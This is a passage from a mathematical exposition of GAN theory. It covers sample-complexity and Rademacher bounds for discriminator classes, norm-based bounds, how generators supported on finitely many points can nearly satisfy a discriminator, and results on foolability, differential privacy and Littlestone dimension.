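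The inequality also gives no bound on $\inf_G d_F(P,Q_G)$. In *Statistical Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks for Distribution Estimation*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2020) object that the bounds in earlier papers are useful only if some generator in the class comes close to the data in neural net distance, and that none of those papers shows how to build one.

### Rademacher complexity

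The number of parameters is a crude measure of what a discriminator class can do. Rademacher complexity measures the class on the sample itself. Toss a fair coin for each sample point to get random signs $\xi_i = \pm 1$, and ask how well the best function in $F$ can match them:

$$R_m(F) = \mathbb{E}\, \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m \xi_i f(x_i) .$$

A class with a single function has complexity 0, because the signs cancel on average. A class that can produce any pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample has complexity 1, however large the sample. The class of unrestricted discriminators can do this, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that total variation, like Jensen-Shannon divergence, does not generalise at any sample size.

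The inequality $\mathbb{E}\, d_F(P,\hat P) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\, R_m(F)$ links $R_m(F)$ to GANs. Yang proves it with a classical argument that introduces a second, hypothetical sample of the same size from $P$. The true average of $f$ is the expected average over that sample, so the expected largest gap between $P$ and $\hat P$ is at most the expected largest gap between the two samples. Swapping a point with the corresponding point in the other sample doesn't change the joint distribution, so each difference can be multiplied by a random sign without changing the expected largest gap. The largest signed average of the differences is at most the largest signed average over one sample plus the largest over the other, and each of these has expectation $\mathbb{E}\, R_m(F)$.

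If scores lie in $[-\Delta,\Delta]$, replacing one sample point moves $d_F(P,\hat P)$ by at most $2\Delta/m$. McDiarmid's inequality, an extension of Hoeffding's to functions of many independent variables, then keeps the distance near its average. With the oracle inequality, this gives the main bound of Zhang and colleagues. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$d_F(P,Q) \ \le\ \inf_G d_F(P,Q_G) + 4\,\mathbb{E}\,R_m(F) + 2\Delta\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{m}} + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}} .$$

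For linear discriminators, Rademacher complexity gives a bound that does not grow with the number of parameters, unlike a bound based on counting them. Suppose the data lie in the unit ball and the discriminators are $w \cdot x$ with $w$ of length at most 1. The $w$ that best matches the random signs $\xi_i$ points along $\sum \xi_i x_i$. Because the signs are independent, the squared length of that sum averages at most $m$, so the complexity is at most $1/\sqrt m$. For 50,000 images this bound is 0.0045, whether an image has a thousand pixels or a million.

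Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar result for a single ReLU neuron, which computes $\max(v \cdot x + b, 0)$. Their argument extends to networks with one hidden layer of any width, provided that the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most 1. Such a network computes a weighted average of neurons, up to signs, and an average can't match the random signs better than its best member. With 50,000 images in the unit ball, the excess distance is, with 99% probability, below 0.1 plus the optimisation error, even for a network with a million neurons. For the kernel functions behind MMD, with $k(x,x) \le 1$, the same theorem gives a bound of 0.045 instead of 0.1. The MMDs between the coin and its two bad generators are much larger, at 0.66 and 0.60.

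### Dudley's entropy integral

For deeper networks no one can usually compute the complexity directly, but covering numbers bound it. A single net forces a compromise, since a coarse one leaves a large error between net points and a fine one has many more points. Richard Dudley's chaining method uses a whole series of nets, each twice as fine as the last. It writes every function as a coarse approximation plus a chain of corrections. The finer corrections are more numerous but also smaller, so random signs can exploit them less. Adding up the contributions gives an integral. In the version that Yang proves, for functions with values in $[-B,B]$,

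$$R_m(F) \ \le\ 4 \inf_{0 < s < B/2} \Big( s + \frac{3}{\sqrt m} \int_s^{B/2} \sqrt{\log N(u)}\; du \Big),$$

where $N(u)$ is the covering number at scale $u$, with the distance between two functions measured by their largest difference on the sample.

The earlier net for $p$ parameters gives $N(u) \le (3L/u)^p$. The integrand then grows slowly enough as $u$ shrinks that the integral down to zero is finite, and the complexity is at most a constant times $\sqrt{p \log L/m}$ when $L$ is well above 1. The required sample size is of order $p \log L/\varepsilon^2$, which removes the factor $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ that appears in the single-net proof.

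For the network with a million parameters, the entropy integral improves on the simple single-net proof only at errors far too small to matter. Centring the scores on zero gives $B = 1/2$, and the integral then bounds the complexity by about $7.2\sqrt{p/m}$. With this bound, an error of 0.1 takes about 83 billion samples, twelve times as many as with the simple proof, because the constants in the chaining bound are larger.

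The bound also depends on the parameter set. Zhang and colleagues let each parameter range over $[-1,1]$, which gives a cube whose corners lie $\sqrt p$ from the centre, and they run the integral across the cube's full width. Their complexity bound is proportional to $pL$, so the required sample size grows as $p^2L^2/\varepsilon^2$. For $p = 10^6$ and $L = 10$ that is about $10^{19}$ samples. Stopping the integral at the range of the scores would reduce the factor $p$ in the complexity bound to $\sqrt p$.

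### Bounds that measure the weights

Wide networks can have many weights and still compute fairly simple functions, so another family of bounds uses the size of the weights, measured by matrix norms, in place of their number. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, which equals its largest singular value. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, or equivalently of its squared singular values. For activations with slope at most 1, such as ReLU, the product of the spectral norms across layers bounds how fast the network's output can change with its input.

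*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced a training method that divides each weight matrix of the discriminator by its spectral norm. It thereby searches for a discriminator among functions of limited steepness. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a norm-based bound could explain its success. They took a result by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky on the complexity of deep networks and combined it with their own theorem. For ReLU networks with $\ell$ layers, spectral norms at most $s_j$ and row lengths that sum to at most $b_j$ in layer $j$, the excess distance is, up to logarithms and the size of the inputs, of order

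$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\ \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{\ell} s_j\Big) \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{\ell} (b_j/s_j)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2} .$$

The bound no longer depends on the number of parameters, but it grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms. Ten layers, each with spectral norm 2, multiply the error bound by 1,024 and the required sample size by about a million. Chen and colleagues criticise the bound for this exponential dependence on depth.

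Spectral normalisation makes the product 1, so the bound can no longer grow exponentially with depth, but it still depends on the row lengths. In a layer of width $w$, each of the $w$ rows may have length up to 1, so $b_j$ can reach $w$ and the bound can reach $w\,\ell^{3/2}/\sqrt m$. *On Computation and Generalization of GANs with Spectrum Control* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) improved this to $\sqrt{w^2\ell/m}$, up to logarithms. The paper describes the gain over the earlier bound as up to exponential in the depth, but for a network that is already spectrally normalised it is closer to a factor of $\ell$. Since $w^2\ell$ is roughly the number of weights $p$ in the network, even the improved bound requires a sample of order $p/\varepsilon^2$.

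Ji and Liang (2018), in *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance*, replaced spectral norms with Frobenius norms and removed the width. For ReLU networks of depth $\ell$ with Frobenius norms at most $M_j$, inputs of length at most $\Gamma$ and $m$ samples from each distribution, the measured distance differs from the true one by at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt 2\; \Gamma \prod_j M_j}{\sqrt m}\, \Big(2\sqrt{\ell \log 2} + \sqrt{\log(1/\delta)} + \sqrt 2\Big)$$

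with probability at least $1-\delta$. With ten layers, $\Gamma = 1$, every $M_j = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, an error of 0.1 takes about 62,000 samples, barely more than CIFAR-10 contains.

Ji and Liang also proved a lower bound. For any method of estimating the distance from $m$ samples of each distribution, some pair of distributions makes it err by at least $0.17\,\Gamma \prod_j M_j/\sqrt m$ with probability at least 1/4. The proof constructs two pairs that are hard to tell apart from $m$ samples but whose neural net distances differ. Every method's worst-case error therefore shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt m$ and grows at least in proportion to the product of the norms. Ji and Liang left a factor of $\sqrt\ell$ between their upper and lower bounds unresolved, and the constants are much further apart. In the example with 62,000 samples, the lower bound shows only that one or two samples are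 too few.

The upper bound has a version for unbounded data, which applies to the Gaussian $N(0, I/d)$ with $d = 1000$. Measured by ten-layer discriminators whose weight matrices have Frobenius norms of 1, two samples of 10,000 points each are at most 0.17 apart with 99% probability, compared with at least 1.1 in Wasserstein distance. The 0.17 bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of points in each sample.

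Yang instead limits the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of a layer's weight matrix, and $K$ is the product of these limits over the layers. For inputs with entries in $[-1,1]$ and $\ell$ hidden layers, the complexity is at most $2K\sqrt{\ell + 2 + \log(d+1)}/\sqrt m$, so the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image add only about 8 under the square root. The complexity is also at least $K/(2\sqrt{2m})$, so it does grow with $K$. The first Wasserstein GANs clipped weights at 0.01, which limits the row sum to 1 in a layer with 100 inputs but to 5.12 in one with 512. Five layers with 512 inputs each allow $K$ to reach about 3,500.

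Whether a norm-based bound is tighter than one based on the parameter count depends on the weights. The table is for a ten-layer network with nine square matrices of width 316 and a final unit vector, about 900,000 weights in all. Every matrix has spectral norm 1, and the target error is 0.1. The column for Jiang and colleagues leaves out constants and logarithms, so it is optimistic.

| Singular values of each matrix | Product of Frobenius norms | Samples, Ji and Liang | Samples, Jiang and colleagues |
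|---|---|---|---|
| One equal to 1, the rest 0 | 1 | 62,000 | 100 million |
| Four equal to 1, the rest 0 | 512 | 16 billion | 100 million |
| All equal to 1 | about $2 \times 10^{11}$ | about $2 \times 10^{27}$ | 100 million |

The last row is so extreme because its bound limits only the Frobenius norm, so it also covers many networks that are not spectrally normalised. A matrix with 316 singular values of 1 has the same Frobenius norm as a matrix with only one nonzero singular value, equal to 17.8, and nine layers of the second kind could magnify a difference between two inputs by a factor of about $2 \times 10^{11}$.

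Successful discriminators appear to be closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. Jiang and colleagues found that the usual implementation of spectral normalisation, which estimates the spectral norm with one step of an iterative method, also keeps the smaller singular values from decaying quickly. On the STL-10 image dataset, this implementation had an inception score (an automatic rating of image quality and variety) of 8.83, against 8.69 for a method that only truncates the singular values at 1 and 8.77 for one that pushes them all towards 1. They conjectured that slow decay helps and designed penalties to encourage it. These penalties produced better images than spectral normalisation on STL-10 and on the larger ImageNet dataset. Slow decay raises the Frobenius norms, so the changes that improved the images weakened Ji and Liang's bound.

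## Does satisfying the discriminator mean the distribution has been learned?

If the neural net distance is exactly zero and the discriminator class is rich enough, the generator has learned the distribution. But training never reaches exactly zero. At any fixed positive distance, a generator that produces only a limited number of images can satisfy the discriminator. Arora and colleagues derived this limitation from the same covering argument that bounds the sample size.

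### The covering argument in reverse

Let $\hat P$ be the empirical distribution of $m$ draws from $P$. If $m$ is at least the sample size that the covering theorem requires, then $d_{F,\phi}(P, \hat P) \le \varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - e^{-p}$. So there is a distribution on about $p/\varepsilon^2$ points, up to logarithmic factors, that a discriminator with $p$ parameters cannot separate from $P$ by more than $\varepsilon$.

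The proof takes two lines. The covering theorem shows that replacing $P$ by $\hat P$ changes the average of $\phi(1-D_v)$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, for every discriminator at once. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\phi(D_v)] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\phi(1-D_v)] \ \le\ \mathbb{E}_P[\phi(D_v) + \phi(1-D_v)] + \varepsilon/2 \ \le\ 2\phi(1/2) + \varepsilon/2 ,$$

where the last step uses the concavity of $\phi$. Subtracting $2\phi(1/2)$ gives the distance.

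This closeness means that if $\hat P$ is the training set, a small loss on it implies a small loss on $P$. But if $\hat P$ is the generator's output, it also means that a generator that can produce only $m$ images scores almost as well as a perfect one. With $\phi(t) = t$, the distance $d_F(P,\hat P)$ is both the loss of a perfect generator on the sample and the distance from $P$ of a generator that copies the sample.

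For the discriminator with a million parameters and $L = 10$, repeating the earlier calculation with a net at scale 0.00025 shows that some set of about 520 million images is within distance 0.1 of $P$. (Training needed billions because that theorem covers two distributions and requires near certainty.) A generator that produces that many images has hardly collapsed. But the number grows only in proportion to $p$, up to logarithms, while the variety of a real distribution can grow exponentially with its dimension.

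More data for the discriminator does not help, because the corollary already compares $\hat P$ with the true $P$, as if the supply of real images were unlimited. Arora and colleagues attribute the limit to the discriminator's capacity. Extra images make each average more accurate but add no discriminators to the class. Arora and colleagues also note earlier results of this kind in the study of pseudorandomness, which concerns simple distributions that no test of limited complexity can tell apart from random ones.

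The corollary also covers generators that have not memorised the training set. The $m$ points can be fresh draws from $P$, and Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, stress that such a generator might share no image with the training set. Comparing generated images with their nearest training examples would not expose it. Arora and colleagues suggest that the generator's images could still look realistic to people if human vision is a network of moderate capacity.

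### Adding an encoder

Two GAN variants, BiGAN and ALI, train a third network, the encoder $E$, which takes an image and predicts the noise that would have produced it. The discriminator receives pairs, either a real image with its code, $(x, E(x))$, or a generated image with its noise, $(G(z), z)$. *Generalized Adversarially Learned Inference* (2020) restates that, with an optimal, unrestricted discriminator, training minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions of pairs. The designers hoped that learning to invert the generator would produce meaningful codes and reduce mode collapse, the loss of much of the target distribution's variety.

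The covering proof does not extend directly to GANs with an encoder. Proving that the encoder is not a safeguard requires constructing one, and it should be smaller than the discriminator so that the discriminator could compute codes for itself. Nobody can write down a small network that recovers meaningful codes from photographs. *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (Arora, Risteski and Zhang, 2017) avoids this problem by using an encoder that produces meaningless codes.

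The construction assumes that some pixels of every real image, say every hundredth, carry independent Gaussian noise that a viewer would not notice. The encoder outputs those pixels as the code, which takes one weight per code coordinate. The generator stores $m$ images drawn from the data and divides the space of noise vectors $z$ into $m$ regions of equal probability, one per stored image. Given $z$, it outputs the image for the region containing $z$, with $z$ written into the noisy pixels.

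In both kinds of pair, the code now matches the noisy pixels exactly. The only difference is that a real picture is independent of its code, while in a generated pair the code's region determines the picture. A discriminator could use this only by storing which picture belongs to which region, and with too few parameters it cannot do so for enough of them. In the proof, the average over all random choices of the $m$ stored images reproduces the real distribution of pairs exactly. A concentration inequality and a net over the discriminators then show that most individual choices come close to that average for every discriminator. The theorem gives a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ between the two averages of $\phi(D)$ when

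$$m = \frac{p\,\Delta^2 \log^2(p \Delta L L_\phi/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2} ,$$

which is the earlier count with an extra logarithm. Here $m$ counts pictures apart from their noisy pixels, which still vary. A ReLU network with a number of weights proportional to $m$ times the number of pixels can implement the generator.

The theorem also holds for finite training samples of at least $m$ images, and it appears again in the 2018 conference paper *Do GANs learn the distribution?* by the same three researchers. The theorem's most artificial assumption is the noisy pixels, which Arora, Risteski and Zhang say they could replace with the assumption that a small network can extract a few random bits from natural images. They leave open whether training avoids such solutions, and ALI did produce somewhat more varied faces than a standard GAN in Arora and Zhang's tests.

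### When the distance is exactly zero

Zhang and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They call a class $F$ discriminative if $d_F(P,Q) = 0$ only when $P = Q$. They prove that $F$ is discriminative if its linear span, the set of all finite combinations $\alpha_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i f_i$ with $f_i$ in $F$, is dense in the bounded continuous functions. This means that for any bounded continuous function and any chosen error, some combination stays within that error of the function everywhere.

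Suppose $d_F(P,Q) = 0$. Every $f$ in $F$ then has the same average under $P$ and $Q$, and by linearity so does every linear combination of these functions. If a combination stays within $\eta$ of a bounded continuous function $g$, the averages of $g$ under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most $2\eta$. Since $\eta$ can be as small as we like, the two averages are equal. This holds for every bounded continuous function, and these averages determine a distribution, so $P = Q$.

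On a compact space, density is also necessary. For example, straight lines on $[-1,1]$ span only straight lines. The quantity $\tfrac12 f(-1) + \tfrac12 f(1) - f(0)$ is the difference between the average of $f$ under the fair coin and under the generator that always outputs 0. It is zero for every line but not for every continuous function, so lines cannot separate these two distributions. In general, if the span is not dense, a theorem of functional analysis guarantees that a quantity of this kind exists, and its positive and negative parts give two distributions that $F$ cannot separate.

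Single-neuron discriminators are enough to meet the condition. Let $F$ contain the functions $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ for all weights $w$ and biases $b$. Its span is the set of networks with one hidden layer of any width. By a classical theorem, these networks can approximate every continuous function on a compact set if and only if the activation $\sigma$ is not a polynomial. For ReLU, the weights need not be large. Since $\max(\lambda t, 0) = \lambda \max(t, 0)$ for positive $\lambda$, the neurons whose vector $(w,b)$ has length 1 have the same span. The neuron $\max(x,0)$ averages 1/2 on the coin and 0 on the generator stuck at 0. The single-neuron distance between them is 0.5, whereas the distance using linear discriminators was zero.

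Zhang and colleagues' further claim that sigmoid neurons with bounded weights fail the test seems too pessimistic. The derivatives of $\sigma(wx+b)$ with respect to $w$ at $w = 0$ are multiples of the powers of $x$, so combinations of neurons with tiny weights can approximate any polynomial, and hence any continuous function on a compact set. The coefficients are very large, though, which makes the resulting distance very weak.

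The theorem extends to distances that tend to zero. If the span is dense and $d_F(P,Q_n) \to 0$, then $Q_n$ converges weakly to $P$, meaning that the average of every bounded continuous function under $Q_n$ converges to its average under $P$. The converse holds if the functions in $F$ share a bound on their values and steepness. On a compact space, a sequence of generators therefore converges in Wasserstein distance exactly when it converges in the single-neuron distance.

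A similar result holds for the logarithmic objective, whose discriminator ends in an activation that keeps the score in range. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on this activation, zero loss implies that the functions computed before it have equal averages under the two distributions. If those functions have a dense span, zero loss again implies that the distributions are equal.

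### Small but not zero

The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues' theorem concerns a distance of exactly zero or a sequence of distances that tends to zero, while the corollary shows that a bad generator exists within a tolerance fixed in advance. If the discriminator class is discriminative, the bad generator's distance is positive but smaller than that tolerance.

A finite set of points can be close to a distribution in the distance defined by single neurons but far from it in Wasserstein distance. Let $P$ be uniform on the unit ball in 100 dimensions, and let $F$ be the ReLU neurons with $(w,b)$ of length 1. The Rademacher bound for $F$ implies that some set of $m$ points is within $4\sqrt2/\sqrt m$ of $P$ in the distance defined by $F$, and this bound is the same in any dimension. But the points within $r$ of the set have total probability at most $m r^{100}$. Taking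 $r = 1/2$ shows that if $m$ is far below $2^{100}$, nearly all the mass of $P$ must move more than $1/2$ to reach the set.

| Points the generator can produce | Single-neuron distance from P | Wasserstein distance from P |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at the centre | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 320,000 | At most 0.01 | At least 0.87 |
| 32 million | At most 0.001 | At least 0.83 |
| 3.2 billion | At most 0.0001 | At least 0.79 |

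The theorem requires every entry in the middle column to be nonzero. But a generator that outputs only the centre of the ball scores only 0.04, and no loss curve would show how much of the ball it misses.

Making the discriminator wider does not fix this. *Integral Probability Metrics Meet Neural Networks* (Paik, Celentano and colleagues, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer, any number of neurons and a limit on the total size of their weights. It proves that a single neuron always achieves the largest gap between two samples, and that a statistical test based on this gap detects any fixed difference between $P$ and $Q$ as the sample grows. The detection result does not cover the rows of the table, because they change with $m$.

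### What a small distance guarantees

A function outside $F$ can still have nearly equal averages under $P$ and $Q$ if functions in $F$ combine cheaply to produce it. Zhang and colleagues measure the cost by the F-variation norm. For $g$ in the span of $F$,

$$\|g\|_{F,1} = \inf\Big\{ \sum_i |w_i| \ :\ g = w_0 + \sum_i w_i f_i,\ \ f_i \in F \Big\},$$

the smallest total weight with which one can write $g$. The constant $w_0$ is free because it has the same average under every distribution. For any such way of writing $g$,

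$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P\, g - \mathbb{E}_Q\, g\big| \ \le\ \sum_i |w_i|\, \big|\mathbb{E}_P f_i - \mathbb{E}_Q f_i\big| \ \le\ \Big(\sum_i |w_i|\Big)\, d_F(P,Q),$$

and taking the cheapest one gives the bound $\|g\|_{F,1}\, d_F(P,Q)$.

In the coin example, $|x| = \max(x,0) + \max(-x,0)$ has a total weight of 2, so the bound is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. This equals the gap between the coin, where $|x|$ averages 1, and the constant 0. A narrow triangular bump of height 1 that falls to zero at distance $\delta$ on either side needs a much larger total weight, about $4/\delta$, because its slope changes by $4/\delta$ in all and each neuron of weight 1 changes the slope by at most 1. For $\delta = 0.01$ the total weight is about 400. Even a neural net distance of 0.01 then allows the averages of the bump to differ by 4, which is no restriction, since they lie between 0 and 1.

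Larger discriminators can also help even when a single neuron is already discriminative. Enlarging $F$ never raises the norm of any $g$ and may lower it, so the same distance can give a stronger guarantee.

Most continuous functions are not in the span but only near it. Let $\epsilon(r)$ be the error left when one approximates $g$ with combinations of cost at most $r$. Replacing $g$ by its approximation changes each of the two averages by at most $\epsilon(r)$, so

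$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P\, g - \mathbb{E}_Q\, g\big| \ \le\ \inf_{r \ge 0}\ \big\{\, 2\epsilon(r) + r\, d_F(P,Q) \,\big\} .$$

If $\epsilon(r)$ shrinks like $r^{-\kappa}$, the two terms balance at $r = d_F^{-1/(\kappa+1)}$, and the bound is of order $d_F^{\kappa/(\kappa+1)}$.

### Halving the error in ten dimensions

Zhang and colleagues applied this to bounded-Lipschitz distance, the IPM over functions that are 1-Lipschitz and have values between −1 and 1. On the unit ball it equals Wasserstein distance, because subtracting $f(0)$ from a 1-Lipschitz function leaves values in that range. For single ReLU neurons in $d$ dimensions, a result by Francis Bach gives $\kappa = 2/(d+1)$, up to logarithms, and therefore

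$$d_{BL}(P,Q) \ \lesssim\ d_F(P,Q)^{2/(d+3)} .$$

If some generator in the class matches $P$ and training finds the optimum, the single-neuron distance is of order $m^{-1/2}$, but the resulting bound on the bounded-Lipschitz error shrinks only as $m^{-1/(d+3)}$.

With $d = 10$, halving the bound on the neural net distance takes 4 times the data, while halving the bound on the bounded-Lipschitz distance takes $2^{13} = 8192$ times as much. If the unknown constant is 1, getting the bounded-Lipschitz bound down to 0.1 would take a neural net distance of about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and some $10^{13}$ samples.

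A better proof could not improve Zhang and colleagues' exponent much. For the uniform distribution on the unit ball, some $m$-point generator has a single-neuron distance of at most $4\sqrt2\, m^{-1/2}$ but a Wasserstein distance of at least $\tfrac{d}{d+1} m^{-1/d}$. Any guarantee of the form $d_{BL} \le C\, d_F^{\,a}$ must therefore have $a \le 2/d$. In ten dimensions that limit is 0.2, and theirs is 0.154.

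The rate is slow because every bounded Lipschitz function, however jagged, must have nearly the right average. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ReLU integral probability metric and its applications*, relaxed this requirement by measuring error with functions of smoothness $\beta$, roughly the number of derivatives that must stay bounded. The exponent becomes $2\beta/(d+3)$ when $\beta$ is below $(d+3)/2$, which matches Zhang and colleagues' result at $\beta = 1$. Above that threshold the exponent is 1, so the error over all such functions is at most a constant times the single-neuron distance. The table gives the rates for $d = 10$, assuming no modelling or optimisation error and omitting logarithmic factors.

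| Functions that define the error | Guaranteed rate | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Single ReLU neurons | $m^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| Smoothness 7 | $m^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| Smoothness 3 | $m^{-3/13}$ | About 20 times |
| Bounded Lipschitz | $m^{-1/13}$ | 8192 times |

The constants still depend on the dimension and the smoothness, and in 100 dimensions the smoothness threshold rises to 51.5 derivatives. Bounding the KL divergence by the discriminator's distance requires the log ratio of the two densities to lie in or near the span of $F$.

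### The trade-off between discrimination and generalisation

Zhang and colleagues express the trade-off by requiring that $d_F(P,Q_n) \to 0$ if and only if $Q_n$ converges weakly to $P$. The discriminator class $F$ must be large enough that a vanishing distance implies weak convergence, and small enough that weak convergence makes the distance vanish, preferably at the rate $1/\sqrt m$ when $Q_n$ is the empirical distribution.

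For finite samples, fix an evaluation metric $d_H$ and let $\Phi_F(t)$ be the largest value of $d_H(P,Q)$ among all pairs with $d_F(P,Q) \le t$. This function measures discrimination, and smaller values are better. The sampling error $d_F(P,\hat P)$ measures generalisation. The oracle inequality then gives

$$d_H(P,Q) \ \le\ \Phi_F\Big( \inf_G d_F(P,Q_G) + 2\, d_F(P,\hat P) + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}} \Big).$$

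Enlarging $F$ cannot lower $d_F$ for any pair of distributions. The set of pairs with $d_F \le t$ therefore shrinks or stays the same, and so does $\Phi_F(t)$, while the sampling error inside the brackets grows or stays the same. Doubling every score doubles the sampling error and every other distance, so the result is unchanged. A limit on the weights therefore matters only if it changes more than the scale of the functions the network can compute.

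The comparison of four discriminator classes below uses bounded-Lipschitz distance as the evaluation metric and assumes that the data lie in the unit ball, $d > 2$, and the target has a density.

| Discriminator class | Largest bounded-Lipschitz distance when $d_F \le t$ | Sampling error $d_F(P,\hat P)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lines $w \cdot x$, with $w$ of length at most 1 | Stays away from 0 as $t$ shrinks | Order $m^{-1/2}$ |
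| Single ReLU neurons | Order $t^{2/(d+3)}$ | Order $m^{-1/2}$ |
| All 1-Lipschitz functions | At most $t$ | Order $m^{-1/d}$ |
| All functions with values from −1 to 1 | At most $t$ | 2 at every sample size |

By this measure, single-neuron discriminators have a slightly weaker guarantee than the full Lipschitz class, $m^{-1/(d+3)}$ compared with $m^{-1/d}$. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slow rate to the evaluation metric, which is demanding for any method, and not to GAN training. The neural class has the advantage of defining a distance that training can approximately compute and that can be estimated well from a moderate sample.

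The last row also looks worse than it has to, because a generator trained under total variation can still be close to $P$ in a weaker metric, as Zhang and colleagues note. Yang's inequality makes this precise by capping the sampling error, here at order $m^{-1/d}$. But the cap helps only if the generator comes close to the sample under the distance used in training, and under total variation a generator can do that only by reproducing the training points exactly.

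## Which discriminator classes can be satisfied without copying the sample?

A generator that copies enough training examples comes within any chosen tolerance of the real distribution, as measured by a neural discriminator. In *Synthetic Data Generators*, Bousquet, Livni and Moran (2020) determined which discriminator classes a generator can satisfy by copying, and which it can still satisfy under rules that exclude copying. Each discriminator $f$ in their class $F$ takes the value 1 or 0, so its average under a distribution is the probability that $f$ equals 1. They also let $F$ contain $1-f$ for every $f$, which leaves the IPM unchanged.

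### When copying is enough

Bousquet and colleagues call $F$ foolable if some algorithm can take a sample from any target $P$ and, with probability at least $1-\delta$, output a distribution $Q$ with $d_F(P,Q) < \varepsilon$. The sample size must be at most polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$ and cannot depend on $P$.

Whether a discriminator class can be satisfied without copying the sample depends on its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters. A class shatters a set of points if its functions produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s on them. For example, the class of functions that equal 1 inside some interval of the line and 0 outside it has VC dimension 2. An interval can contain both of two given points, either one, or neither, but it can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one, so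 the class shatters two points but not three.

In Bousquet and colleagues' restatement of the 1971 VC theorem, $F$ is foolable exactly when its VC dimension $v$ is finite. Returning the training sample then works if the sample size is of order $(v + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$.

To see why an infinite VC dimension rules out fooling, take a large set of points that $F$ shatters and let $P$ be uniform on a random half of it. A comparatively small sample gives the generator no information about which unseen points belong to $P$, so on average at most half of its output lands on the unseen points of $P$. Some $f$ in $F$ equals 1 on exactly those points, so its average is nearly 1 under $P$ and at most about 1/2 under $Q$.

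Bousquet and colleagues illustrate copying with a discriminator class made up of all the world's music experts, at most seven billion people. If each expert has a fixed verdict on every tune, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound show that, with 99% probability, every expert's approval rate on about 1,400 random jazz tunes is within 0.1 of that expert's rate for jazz in general. A machine that replays those tunes at random would therefore get nearly the same approval rate as real jazz from every expert, without composing anything.

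Nearly every network architecture can be fooled in this sense. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026) proved in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* that any feedforward network of fixed size has finite sample complexity if its components are definable, meaning they can be described in a mathematical system, such as real arithmetic with the exponential function, where every describable subset of the real line is a finite collection of points and intervals. Convolutional networks and transformers with a fixed sequence length qualify. The weights can be arbitrarily large, whereas the covering argument requires bounded weights.

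The sine function does not qualify, because its zeros are infinitely many separate points. The class of classifiers that output 1 when $\sin(wx) > 0$ has a single weight and infinite VC dimension. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that finite sample complexity is too coarse to distinguish standard architectures. Their theorem gives no usable sample size, because they do not specify how its constant depends on the architecture.

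### Privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect an algorithm's output. An algorithm $M$ is $(\alpha,\beta)$-differentially private if, for any two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and any set $E$ of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(S) \in E] \ \le\ e^{\alpha}\, \Pr[M(S') \in E] + \beta .$$

Bousquet and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as a small constant such as 0.1 and require $\beta$ to shrink faster than any power of $1/m$, where $m$ is the sample size. Copying the sample violates this requirement. The output contains a particular image with probability 1 if the image is in the sample and 0 if another image replaces it, so $\beta$ would have to be 1. Publishing one training image at random also violates it, because each image then appears with probability $1/m$ and $\beta$ would have to be at least that large.

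They also read the definition as a test of originality. A painter accused of plagiarism may be unable to claim that she never saw the original, but she could answer the charge by showing that she might well have painted the same picture without seeing it.

They proved that a generator can fool $F$ privately exactly when $F$ is privately and properly learnable. This means that a differentially private algorithm can take labelled examples and return a member of $F$ whose error rate is close to the lowest in the class. ("Properly" refers to the requirement that the answer belong to $F$.)

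A private $Q$ yields a private learner, because it gives private estimates of every discriminator's average, and these can be used to pick out a good classifier. For the converse, the private learner acts as the discriminator. Telling training examples from generated ones is a classification task, and a discriminator whose average scores on the two differ by $g$ has an error rate of $(1-g)/2$. The learner can therefore find a nearly optimal discriminator while keeping each training example private. The generator uses the training data only through these discriminators, so its output is as private as they are. Each new discriminator reveals a little more about the data, and these privacy losses add up, so the construction needs a generator that succeeds within a bounded number of rounds.

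### A game in rounds

Bousquet and colleagues study the rounds as a separate game. The discriminator knows $P$, and the generator knows only $F$ and $\varepsilon$. In round $t$ the generator submits a distribution $Q_t$ and wins if $d_F(P,Q_t) \le \varepsilon$. Otherwise the discriminator must return some $f_t$ in $F$ whose average is more than $\varepsilon$ higher under $P$ than under $Q_t$. The class is sequentially foolable if some generator strategy wins within a number of rounds polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, for every target $P$ and every sequence of replies. The generator receives no sample to copy, although the replies may still reveal information about the data.

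Here the Littlestone dimension takes the place of the VC dimension. It is defined using complete binary trees with a point at each fork, one branch for yes and one for no. $F$ shatters such a tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some $f$ in $F$ gives all the answers along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree $F$ shatters. It is at least the VC dimension, because placing the points of a shattered set on a tree, one point per level, gives a shattered tree. It also equals the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner who predicts labels one at a time, when some $f$ in $F$ is always right.

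The bounds use the dual Littlestone dimension $\ell^*$, which swaps the roles, with discriminators at the forks and a point of the data space for each path. It is finite exactly when the ordinary Littlestone dimension is. If $T(\varepsilon)$ is the number of rounds the generator needs in the worst case, then

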